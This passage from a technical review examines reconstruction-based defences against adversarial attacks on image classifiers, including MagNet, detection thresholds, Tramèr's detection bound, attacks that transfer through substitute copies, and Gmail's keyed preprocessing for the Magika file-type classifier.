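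| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Adversarial; classifier retrained | Random pixel masks | 93.4% → 85.5% | The same attack: 52.8% |
| IMPure | Adversarial | Noise on patches and features | 100% → 87.5% | MD-FGSM on the bare classifier, 16/255: 57.5% |

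## How is reconstruction error used to reject inputs, and how reliable is it?

A reconstructor trained on clean images can also help decide whether the classifier should answer at all. If the network rebuilds ordinary images closely and attacked ones badly, a large reconstruction error is a sign of an attack. To turn this into a rule, the defender computes

E(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖

for a set of clean validation images, chooses what share of clean images the system may wrongly reject, and sets a threshold τ that only this share of the validation errors exceeds. The system then rejects every input with E(x) > τ. The chosen share is the false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the rule rejects, and lowering τ raises both rates together.

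Meng and Chen preferred the rejection rule for MagNet because it needs no adversarial examples. They point to an earlier detector trained on attacked images, which rejected many clean images when trained on slight perturbations and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

MagNet rejects an input if any of its detectors does. For MNIST it has two detectors, which measure reconstruction error with the L1 and L2 norms, and each may reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images. For CIFAR-10 it has one reconstruction error detector, limited to 0.5%, and two detectors of a different kind, limited to 1% each. Together, the three CIFAR-10 detectors should reject at most about 2.5% of clean images, which roughly accounts for the part of MagNet's clean-accuracy loss that the reformer does not explain.

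The L1 detector catches faint, widespread damage better than the L2 detector does, because small errors in many pixels add up to much more under L1.

Very low false-positive rates are hard to set precisely. Meng and Chen had 5,000 validation images for each dataset, so the five images with the largest reconstruction errors determine the threshold for a 0.1% rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.23%.

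### Comparing the classifier's answers

Some attacked images have a small reconstruction error, yet the classifier's output changes a great deal when it receives r(x) in place of x. MagNet's other detectors use this. They treat f(x) and f(r(x)) as two lists of class probabilities, P and Q, and measure how far apart they are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), where M = ½(P + Q).

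The divergence is zero when the two lists agree and reaches its maximum, log 2 (about 0.69), when they have no class in common.

Classifiers are often so confident that both lists put nearly all the probability on the same class, which makes the divergence tiny. Meng and Chen therefore divide the classifier's raw scores lᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T).

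For example, suppose two classes have raw scores of 20 and 0 before reconstruction, and 8 and 0 after it. Reconstruction has removed more than half of the first class's lead, but at T = 1 that class's probability is above 99.9% both before and after, and the divergence is about 0.0001. At T = 10 its probability falls from 88% to 69%, and the divergence is 0.028.

Each temperature has its own threshold, so detection depends on how far attacked images stand out from clean ones at that temperature. Meng and Chen found that a low temperature worked better on attacks that made the classifier only slightly confident in the wrong class, while a high temperature worked better on attacks that made it very confident. MagNet uses one detector at T = 10 and one at T = 40.

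The test can reject an input only if reconstruction changes the classifier's output. If a perturbation passes through the reconstructor intact, the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after reconstruction, and the divergence between the two outputs stays small. The test is therefore likely to miss the attacks that survive reconstruction best. It also rejects some images that reconstruction would have repaired.

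### Why middling perturbations are the hardest

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* explains that MagNet's detectors are meant to filter out large perturbations, while its reformer corrects small ones. MagNet's accuracy dips at intermediate attack strengths because some perturbations are too large for the reformer to correct but too small for the detectors to reject.

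A linear autoencoder shows how wide this gap can be. Suppose a perturbation has length d and the network keeps a fraction κ of that length. The part it keeps, κd, reaches the classifier. The part it discards has length √(1 − κ²)·d and adds to the reconstruction error. If the clean image already had an error of length e at right angles to the discarded part, the total is

E = √(e² + (1 − κ²)d²).

In the table, e = 2, τ = 3, and the classifier fails when more than 0.5 of the perturbation's length reaches it.

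| Fraction of the perturbation kept, κ | Classifier fails when d exceeds | System rejects when d exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 3.38 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | never rejects |

An attack succeeds if the length of its perturbation falls between the values in the last two columns. This range is narrow when the autoencoder discards most of the perturbation, and it widens quickly as the perturbation moves into directions that the autoencoder keeps. This is because the reconstruction error measures only the discarded part of the perturbation, while only the kept part affects the classifier. A perturbation that lies entirely within the kept directions is therefore not detected and reaches the classifier at full strength.

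The CIFAR-10 results in the MagNet paper show that larger perturbations can be easier to handle. Against an iterative attack, the system repaired or rejected 76.3% of attacked images at an L2 limit of 0.25 and 83.3% at 0.50. With an L-infinity limit, the share rose from 96.0% at 0.010 to 99.9% at 0.025. These attacks were generated without taking MagNet into account. An attacker who knew about the detectors would have a reason to use medium-sized perturbations, or to lower the reconstruction error directly.

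### Other ways to use the error

An attack changes the predicted label but leaves most of the image alone. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to detect attacks. Its classifier is a capsule network, whose last layer has a group of numbers, called a capsule, for each class. These numbers describe how that class appears in the image, such as the slant of a digit. A small reconstruction network then rebuilds the whole image from only the predicted class's capsule. If an attack makes the classifier read a 4 as a 9, the reconstruction network must rebuild the 4 from a description of a 9, and the result should not match the input.

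Qin and colleagues also built two versions from ordinary convolutional networks. One passes on only the predicted class's features, and the other passes on all features. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on the validation set, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The next table shows the share of attacked images that fooled the classifier and also escaped detection. The attacker had full access to the classifier but did not try to lower the reconstruction error. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

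| Test images | Attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, limit 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 19% | 28% | 63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, limit 0.1 | 51% | 24% | 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 68% | 72% | 87% |
| SVHN | PGD, limit 0.1 | 68% | 89% | 92% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 94% | 90% | 95% |

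Restricting the reconstruction to the predicted class helped considerably on MNIST but made little difference on the house numbers of SVHN, where the detectors missed most attacks. Qin and colleagues attribute the SVHN result to the L2 distance, which is a poor measure of visual similarity in colour images. They expect further problems with ordinary photographs, because the network must also rebuild the background, and a description of the main object contains little information about it.

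*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) attaches a decoder D to the classifier's feature layers E, so that the rebuilt image is D(E(x)). A perturbation has to disturb the features to change the label, and disturbed features should lead to a bad reconstruction. Liu, Yi and colleagues found that no fixed threshold on the reconstruction error separated clean and attacked images perfectly, especially when the attack was weak. They therefore added a second autoencoder, trained on the error images x − D(E(x)) of clean inputs. The second autoencoder's reconstruction error is the anomaly score, which is high when the pattern of errors is unusual as well as when the errors are large.

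DAFAR's threshold is the upper end of an interval that should contain 99.7% of clean scores on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The formula is given as the average score plus zσ/n, where σ is the standard deviation, n is the number of training images, and z is 3 for MNIST and 2 for CIFAR-10. As printed, it puts the threshold almost exactly at the average and would reject about half of all clean images, so the division by n is presumably a misprint. Without that division, normally distributed scores would give false-positive rates of about 0.1% on MNIST and 2.3% on CIFAR-10. DAFAR trains the classifier and decoder together, so unlike MagNet, it cannot simply be added to a finished classifier.

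*Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines MagNet's two signals in a small detector called AEAE. For each image, AEAE computes the reconstruction error and the change in the classifier's output after reconstruction. On ImageNet, the second value records only whether the label changed. An isolation forest trained on 400 clean images then flags unusual pairs of values. The forest consists of many trees, each of which splits the data at random until every point is isolated. Unusual points take fewer splits to isolate, so a short average path through the trees marks an outlier.

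Reconstruction error and change in output complement each other as signals. PGD images had unusually large reconstruction errors but only small changes in output, while Carlini–Wagner images showed the reverse. On CIFAR-10, AEAE detected every FGSM, BIM and PGD image in the main test, 83% of DeepFool images and 79% to 85% of Carlini–Wagner images, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

The results on ImageNet are worse than the average detection rate of 82% suggests, because the detector also rejected many clean images. In several rows of the results, it caught every attacked image, but only 78.1% of the images it rejected were attacks. The test used 50 clean photographs, so with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, it rejected 14 clean ones, or 28%. The Carlini–Wagner rows imply that it rejected 23 of the 50.

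Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared AEAE with MagNet on CIFAR-10. MagNet rejected all FGSM images at a perturbation limit of 32/255 but only 3% at 16/255, which shows how sharply a fixed threshold's detection rate can drop when perturbations are smaller. Averaged over all the attacks in the comparison, MagNet detected 7% of adversarial images and AEAE detected 96%. The comparison is not fair to MagNet, which had a false-positive rate of 0.8% instead of 10% and received no credit for images that its reformer repaired.

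### When the input is randomised first

None of these detectors randomises the input at test time. In the pipeline f(r(t(x))), the reconstruction error also includes damage from the randomiser t, and the defender can measure this error in two ways.

One way to reject inputs is to compare the rebuilt image with the randomised copy and reject those whose error, ‖t(x) − r(t(x))‖, exceeds a threshold. With Gaussian noise, this error mostly measures the noise, even if the autoencoder r recovers the clean image perfectly. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the largest perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 raises the error by only about 0.11, while its standard deviation across noise draws is about 0.18. A threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would then detect only about 15% of attacks.

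Comparing the rebuilt image with the submitted one, ‖x − r(t(x))‖, is the better choice. A perfect reconstructor would give zero for a clean image and about 1.7 for the attacked one. Real reconstructors cannot restore everything the randomiser t destroyed, and what they fail to restore depends on the random draw. The defender therefore has to set the rejection threshold using clean images that have gone through the same randomiser, and make it high enough to allow for unlucky draws.

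Averaging the error over several random draws reduces its spread. For example, suppose that the error is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between clean images and 0.4 between draws (0.5 combined), and that an attack raises the error by 0.6. At a 5% false-positive rate, a single draw detects about 33% of attacks, and an average over 16 draws detects about 60%. More draws can raise this to at most about 64%, because averaging doesn't reduce the variation between images.

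A randomiser adds noise to every legitimate input, and two experiments suggest why a threshold set on untouched images would then fail. Qin and colleagues ran their networks on digits with added Gaussian noise, and every noisy digit that the networks misclassified exceeded the threshold. They reported this only for misclassified digits, but many correctly classified ones probably exceeded the threshold too. Liu, Yi and colleagues measured how far perturbations move the classifier's internal features on MNIST. FGSM and PGD at a limit of 0.3 moved them by an average of 103 and 96, and Gaussian noise of similar strength by 63. An attacked image's features are therefore easier to distinguish from a clean image's than from a noisy one's.

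A random decision also lets an attacker succeed by resubmitting the same image, whereas a fixed rule that rejects an image once will always reject it. If a randomised rule rejects an image 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The system can prevent this by fixing the random draw for each image or by limiting repeated submissions.

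### Unusual inputs that autoencoders rebuild well

Rejecting inputs by their reconstruction error assumes that a network trained on normal data will rebuild abnormal data badly. Anomaly detection, the general task of finding unusual data, has relied on the same assumption, but *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes two ways it fails. Autoencoders can rebuild inputs that lie between groups of normal data (interpolation) and inputs well outside the range of the training data (extrapolation). As a result, some obvious anomalies go undetected. Anomalies can also be missed when their internal representation falls where two normal classes border each other.

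A linear autoencoder gives a simple example of extrapolation. If m is the average image and u is a direction that the network keeps, the network reconstructs m + 1000u with zero error, although no training image resembled it.

Even with denoising, an almost impossible input and an ordinary one can have the same reconstruction error, so a rule based on that error cannot separate them. By the gain formula for linear denoisers, training with noise of variance 0.01 gives a gain of 0.99 along a direction in which clean data have variance 1, and a gain of 0.5 along one in which they have variance 0.01. A value of 10 in the first direction is ten standard deviations from the mean and is reconstructed with an error of 0.1. A value of 0.2 in the second direction is only two standard deviations from the mean and has the same error.

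*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states that a reliable reconstruction error must rise as the probability density of the training data falls. Ordinary training lowers the error on the training data but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. The paper concludes that the network should learn the distribution of the data instead of only minimising its error. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, warns against reading reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

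*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) interprets interpolation and extrapolation as signs that the network can reproduce too wide a range of inputs. It adds that a network can also fail in the opposite way, by losing directions that matter only to one part of the normal data. Clean inputs from that part would then have large errors, and an overall false-positive rate may hide how unevenly the rejections are distributed. For example, a rate of 1% could mean that the system never rejects 95% of clean images but rejects a fifth of the rest.

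These studies concern anomalies in general, and not all of their findings apply to small perturbations. An attacker limited to 8/255 cannot move an image far from the training data, so extrapolation matters less. Good reconstruction between groups and near class borders matters more, because many adversarial examples lie just across a decision boundary. An attacker can also search for such places, whereas ordinary anomalies fall into them only by chance.

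### What a rejection is worth

If attacks are rare, most of the inputs a detector rejects will come from honest users, even if it performs as reported. For example, suppose one in 10,000 inputs is an attack, and a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 rejections, or 0.94%, are attacks.

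In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and q the false-positive rate, the share of rejections that are attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)q).

The false-positive rate has far more influence on the result than the detection rate does.

| False-positive rate | Clean inputs rejected per million | Share of rejections that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (AEAE on CIFAR-10) | 99,990 | 0.09% |
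| 5% (Qin and colleagues) | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% (each MagNet detector on MNIST) | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

All rows use a detection rate of 95% and one attack in 10,000 inputs. AEAE's published precision on CIFAR-10, about 89%, comes from a test in which roughly half of the images were attacks. Reaching the last row would require a much larger validation set than MagNet's 5,000 images, because 0.01% of 5,000 is less than one image.

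A detector with many false alarms can still be worth using. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector in the example catches 95 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true where a person can quickly check the rejected inputs. Qin and colleagues point out that the best threshold depends on how likely an attack is, which the owner usually does not know and the attacker can change.

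Reported reliability also depends on how a study scores rejections. If a system repairs 30 of 100 attacked images, rejects 60 and mislabels 10, it scores 90% if rejections count as successes and 30% if only correct labels count. An owner who can pass rejected images to a person may reasonably prefer the first figure, but it is not comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that must label every image.

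MagNet uses the first kind of scoring, which makes some of its results look odd. On CIFAR-10, its decisions were correct for 99.9% of FGSM images at a limit of 0.025 but for only 86.8% of clean images. This gap does not show that the defence recognises attacked images better than clean ones, because rejection counts as correct for an attacked image and as an error for a clean one. A system that rejected every image would therefore score 100% under every attack.

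### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting attacked images is harder than it seems, and closer in difficulty to labelling them correctly. He defines a detector as robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. A detector that rejects everything fails this definition because it never labels x.

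Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on the same images at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on an input x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

To prove this, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to reach x̂. The detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the search can always find an accepted input x′. Any such x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The detector is robust up to distance ε, so its label for x′ must be correct.

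A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose x = 0 belongs to class A, and the detector outputs A up to 0.2, rejects inputs from 0.2 to 1, and outputs B beyond 1. The detector is robust at distance 1. If the attacker moves the input to 0.5, a search within 0.5 of that input covers 0 to 1 and finds only A. If the attacker moves it to 0.6, the search reaches 1.1 and may return B.

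Tramèr compares the relationship between robust detection and robust classification to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, but the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

The theorem shows that a strong detector would contain the information needed for a strong but very slow classifier. This classifier is not usable in practice because it has to find an accepted input near x̂. That search is a hard optimisation problem through a neural network, and no known method solves it reliably.

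This is a reason to doubt detection claims only if extra computing time during classification is unlikely to make robustness easier. Tramèr thinks it is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that the main limit is a shortage of training data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but still falls well short on new ones. He does not claim to have proved this, and strong detectors would be less surprising if slow search turned out to help a great deal.

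Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a study gave only error rates, he estimated its claim from the bound

robust error ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + clean error.

For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a slow classifier more robust than any that existed. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy with rejection for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Raghuram and colleagues tested an MNIST detector at an L2 distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed that distance could often submit a genuine digit of the wrong class, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

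Most of these studies tested only fixed attacks, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* had already found that many detectors failed even when the attacker did not know about them. Results for certified systems, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem much better. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr lists has 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector has 37% at 8/255.

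The same check can be applied to AEAE. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean error of 5.2%, its false-positive rate is 10%, and it missed none of the PGD images at 8/255. If this held for every attack within that limit, its robust accuracy with rejection would be at least 84.8%, which implies that a classifier with 84.8% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. The best result Tramèr lists at 4/255 is 79%. AEAE also missed no PGD images at 16/255, which would imply 84.8% at 8/255, although Tramèr's best classifier had already fallen to 59% at 10/255. Liu, Zhao and colleagues claim success only against attackers who do not know about the detector, so their results do not contradict the theorem. Much better attacks on AEAE probably exist but were not tried.

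## How much protection remains when the attacker knows only part of the pipeline?

Most favourable results for reconstructors come from tests with oblivious attackers, although papers do not always use that name. *PurSAMERE* calls an attack on the classifier alone "gray-box", while the grey-box attacker in *Keep It Real* can run images through the defence but cannot compute gradients through it. An oblivious test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an attacker who knows more can still use the oblivious attack.

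### Oblivious attacks that get past MagNet

MagNet's reformer and detectors did well in their designers' oblivious tests. Lu, Chen and colleagues found an oblivious attack that usually beats them, which they describe in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. The attack, EAD, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

c·ℓ(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁,

where ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong class, and c and β weight the terms. With β = 0 this is the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a positive β, EAD adds a step after each gradient update: it resets every pixel that has moved by β or less to its original value, and moves every other changed pixel back by β. This favours strong changes to a few pixels over faint changes to many.

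Lu and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset. They counted an attack as successful if MagNet neither rejected the image nor labelled it correctly. At its best setting, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 10% of the MNIST images and 52% of the CIFAR-10 images, while EAD succeeded on 90% and 80%. They then tried to strengthen MagNet by adding the detectors that compare the classifier's output before and after reconstruction, or by widening the autoencoders' layers from 3 filters to 256.

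| Test images | Version of MagNet | Clean accuracy | Best success rate of EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Default | 99.1% | 90.2% |
| MNIST | Two more detectors | 97.8% | 55.6% |
| MNIST | Wider autoencoders | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| MNIST | Both changes | 97.6% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Default | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wider autoencoders | 83.4% | 93.7% |

The wider autoencoders improved the defence against Carlini–Wagner examples but let more EAD examples through. A wider network can copy its input more closely, so it may also copy strong isolated changes, although the study does not test this explanation.

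The EAD figures look somewhat worse for MagNet than they should, for two reasons. The table reports the best result from many attack settings, but an oblivious attacker cannot know which setting works best. Lu and colleagues also attacked a weaker copy of MagNet, because they could not reproduce its published results even with advice from one of its designers. Even so, EAD fooled that copy far more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, and perturbation size does not explain the gap. EAD's perturbations had a larger L2 norm, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also makes larger perturbations at higher confidence settings, and none of those settings fooled MagNet on more than 10% of digits.

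An autoencoder can fail to repair the damage from even a weak oblivious attack. *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested YOLOv5, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects, on 999 photographs of vehicles. The researchers added Perlin noise, a smooth artificial texture, to the photographs and then passed them through an autoencoder trained only on clean images. They measured detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one.

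| Overlap required | Clean | With Perlin noise | After the autoencoder | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 50% to 95% | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 | 14% |
| 75% | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 | None; the score fell further |

Song and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to the autoencoder losing fine detail that a detector needs to place boxes precisely. The design may also explain why so much of the noise remained. The autoencoder halves the image's height and width but keeps 32 values at each position, so its middle layer holds 1.28 million numbers for an image of 480,000. This hardly restricts what passes through, and a network trained without corrupted inputs is likely to learn little more than copying. The attacker here did not use the detector's gradients or any knowledge of the autoencoder, and Song and colleagues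 acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who knew about the defence.

### MagNet's defence by diversity

Meng and Chen accepted that an attacker who knows MagNet's parameters can defeat it, and tried to keep those parameters secret. They took the idea from cryptography, where everyone may know the cipher but not the key. The defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random for each device, session or image. A grey-box attacker who knows the design would then have to find a perturbation that works on all the autoencoders.

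This fails if all the autoencoders behave alike, so Meng and Chen penalise resemblance. For n autoencoders r₁ to rₙ, with average output r̄, the training loss for one image is

Σ ‖x − rᵢ(x)‖₂² − α Σ ‖rᵢ(x) − r̄(x)‖₂²,

leaving aside a constant factor. The first term rewards each autoencoder for accurate reconstruction and the second for differing from the average. If eᵢ is the error rᵢ(x) − x and ē is the average error, the loss rearranges to

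n‖ē‖₂² + (1 − α) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖₂².

For α between 0 and 1, the penalty therefore only makes an individual mistake raise the loss less than a shared one. This encourages the autoencoders to make different small mistakes on clean images, but the defence needs them to respond differently to a perturbation, which the penalty does not require.

Meng and Chen tested eight autoencoders as reformers against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. They removed the detectors because the attack could not handle several networks that decide separately. The defence failed almost completely when the attack targeted the autoencoder in use, but accuracy was between 90.5% and 94.1% when the defender used a different one. When the defender picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was about 81%.

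The rise from 0% to about 80% comes almost entirely from the chance that the defender picks an autoencoder the attacker did not target. That chance is seven in eight, and seven eighths of 92.5% is 81%. If the defender picks at random for each submission, the attacker can resubmit the same image and has a 93% chance of meeting the targeted autoencoder at least once in 20 attempts. The test also used a confidence setting of 0, so the attack stopped as soon as the image crossed the decision boundary for one autoencoder. A small difference in another autoencoder could push the image back across. The experiment did not include an attack designed to fool all eight autoencoders.

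### Training a copy of the defence

Carlini and Wagner made that attempt in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their attacker knew the classifier's parameters and the design of the defence, but not the 16 autoencoders that the defender would use. The attacker trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for an image x′ that minimises

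‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·ℓ_c(x′) + d·ℓ_d(x′).

The first term keeps the change small. The classifier term ℓ_c sums, over all 32 reformers, how far the attacker's chosen class falls short of beating every other class by a margin of 1. The detector term ℓ_d sums how far the image exceeds each detector's threshold, and is zero once every detector accepts the image. Including the detectors as a loss term removes the obstacle that had led Meng and Chen to leave them out.

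The attacker allowed for differences between their autoencoders and the defender's in two ways. The margin of 1 put the image slightly past the decision boundary, and the attacker's thresholds rejected 1% of clean images, while the defender's rejected 0.1%. An image that passed the attacker's stricter thresholds would therefore probably pass the defender's.

| Test images | System | Attack success | Mean L2 distortion |
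|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Classifier alone | 100% | 1.64 |
| MNIST | MagNet | 99% | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier alone | 100% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | MagNet | 100% | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Even with that increase, the CIFAR-10 changes had only about a quarter of the L2 norm that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. The attacks were targeted, which is harder than causing any wrong label, and Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings. They do not mention the penalty on resemblance between autoencoders, so their defender may have had a less diverse set than Meng and Chen intended.

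They recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security should train a copy of the defence and attack through it. Attacking only the bare classifier greatly understates what a grey-box attacker can do.

### Why examples transfer between separately trained copies

Besides having the same design, the copies feed the same classifier and learn to rebuild the same kind of image, so they probably approach the same function, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues' face denoisers did.

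A simple model shows why attacking many copies helps the attacker. Suppose a small perturbation δ raises the wrong class's score through copy j by (w + vⱼ)·δ. The vector w is common to all copies, while vⱼ is specific to copy j and perpendicular to w and to every other copy's v. An attacker who optimises against one copy puts part of the perturbation along v₁, which has no effect on any other copy. If the attacker averages over N copies, the copy-specific parts shrink and the perturbation points more nearly along w.

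The table gives the effect on an unseen copy, as a share of what a white-box attack of the same size would achieve there.

| Share of the squared gradient that is common | Attack on 1 copy | 8 copies | 32 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 50% | 67% | 70% | 71% |
| One quarter | 25% | 43% | 48% | 50% |

This explains both sets of results. An attack that stops exactly at the boundary of one copy falls short on another, as in Meng and Chen's test. But an attacker with 32 copies that share half of their squared gradient can make up the shortfall with a perturbation about 1.4 times as long. More diversity forces the attacker to use a longer perturbation, but it cannot eliminate the common part, because every autoencoder has to preserve the information that the classifier needs.

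Adversarial examples can also transfer between purifiers of different designs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations through a single diffusion purifier and tested them on eight other purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and other diffusion models. With perturbations limited to 4/255, the attack succeeded on average 80.4% of the time on images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. Every pipeline used the same classifier, which made the attack easier, but Wang and colleagues note that weak purifiers were still poor substitutes for strong diffusion purifiers when computing perturbations to attack the latter. None of the eight was an autoencoder, but the result still counts against a defence that switches at random between purifiers, since one perturbation may work on most of them.

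### Attackers who can only send queries

Some attackers have no copy of the classifier and can only submit images and read the outputs. In a typical search, the attacker makes a small change to the image, checks whether the score of the correct class falls, and keeps the change if it does. With enough queries, this can work almost as well as following a gradient.

Randomness makes it harder for the attacker to tell whether a trial change helped. Suppose a change raises the wrong class's score by 0.01. If the defence is fixed, the attacker can detect this with two queries. If the system picks a purifier at random for each query, and this adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the difference between the two scores, the comparison gives the wrong answer 42% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, the attacker has to average about 68 comparisons.

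*PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a defence based on this idea. It divides an image into patches and sends each patch to a purifier chosen at random from a pool. The purifiers rebuild every pixel from features of its surroundings. Because only one purifier handles each patch, a larger pool adds variety without adding computing time. The purifiers train on adversarial examples from three gradient attacks, so the results are not evidence about reconstructors trained only on clean data.

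The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Square attack, which changes random square regions of the image and keeps those changes that help fool the classifier. The perturbation limit was 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 200 queries | After 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 26.6% | 0.9% |
| One fixed purifier (DISCO) | 86.3% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
| Random noise | 77.1% | 64.1% | 60.5% |
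| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 85.5% | 77.5% | 67.3% |
| PuriDefense with that classifier | 84.6% | 81.5% | 78.7% |

Plain noise gave a great deal of protection, and the fixed purifier gave almost none. After 2,500 queries, accuracy was 16.6 points below its clean level with noise and 16.3 points below with PuriDefense. On this attack, most of the protection seems to come from the randomness, while the purifiers mainly contribute higher clean accuracy, which is how a randomiser and a reconstructor are supposed to divide the work.

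Guo, Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how far a gradient-estimating search can be from finishing after a given number of queries. The bound becomes looser as the purifiers differ more, which leaves room for a slow attack but doesn't prove that the attack will be slow. Their experiment is stronger evidence, but it stops at 2,500 queries. An attacker who can make more queries can repeat each one and average the scores, which leads the search towards images that fool the purifiers on average. Guo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that such images still exist.

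### Hidden preprocessing in Gmail

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much protection several kinds of secrecy gave a deployed system. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type so that the right malware scanner can examine it. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for something else can get it sent to the wrong scanner. Magika has no reconstructor, but its owner can hide its preprocessing step, which reads only 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file.

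Google had published the Magika parameters that Gmail used, so nothing was secret at first. An attacker with those parameters could fool Magika on 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, while keeping the files valid. Nasr and colleagues then considered a defender who keeps a private version of the model.

Retraining the network from a different random start was the simplest option. An attack computed on one substitute network succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the real parameters. Training more substitutes and attacking them jointly raised the success rate most of the way to 90%, as it had for MagNet.

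The defender also hid which bytes the network reads, shifting each of the three segments by up to a few hundred bytes and changing their lengths. This greatly reduced the success of an attack computed on a single substitute. But an attacker who knew the general scheme could train up to 4,096 substitutes with random offsets, which raised the success rate above 90%. Sending probe files took less work. By shifting the content of a file and watching how the classification changed, the attacker could narrow down the real offsets and train substitutes only for the likely ones.

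Nasr and colleagues concluded that there were too few plausible preprocessing steps to stop an attacker from covering them by sampling, so they proposed a step that uses a cryptographic key. Their system divides the 1,536 input bytes into blocks of 16, scrambles each block with one round of the AES cipher under a secret key, and trains the classifier on the result. AES has at least 2¹²⁸ keys, which is too many to cover by sampling. An attacker who trained 512 substitute classifiers with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The step takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

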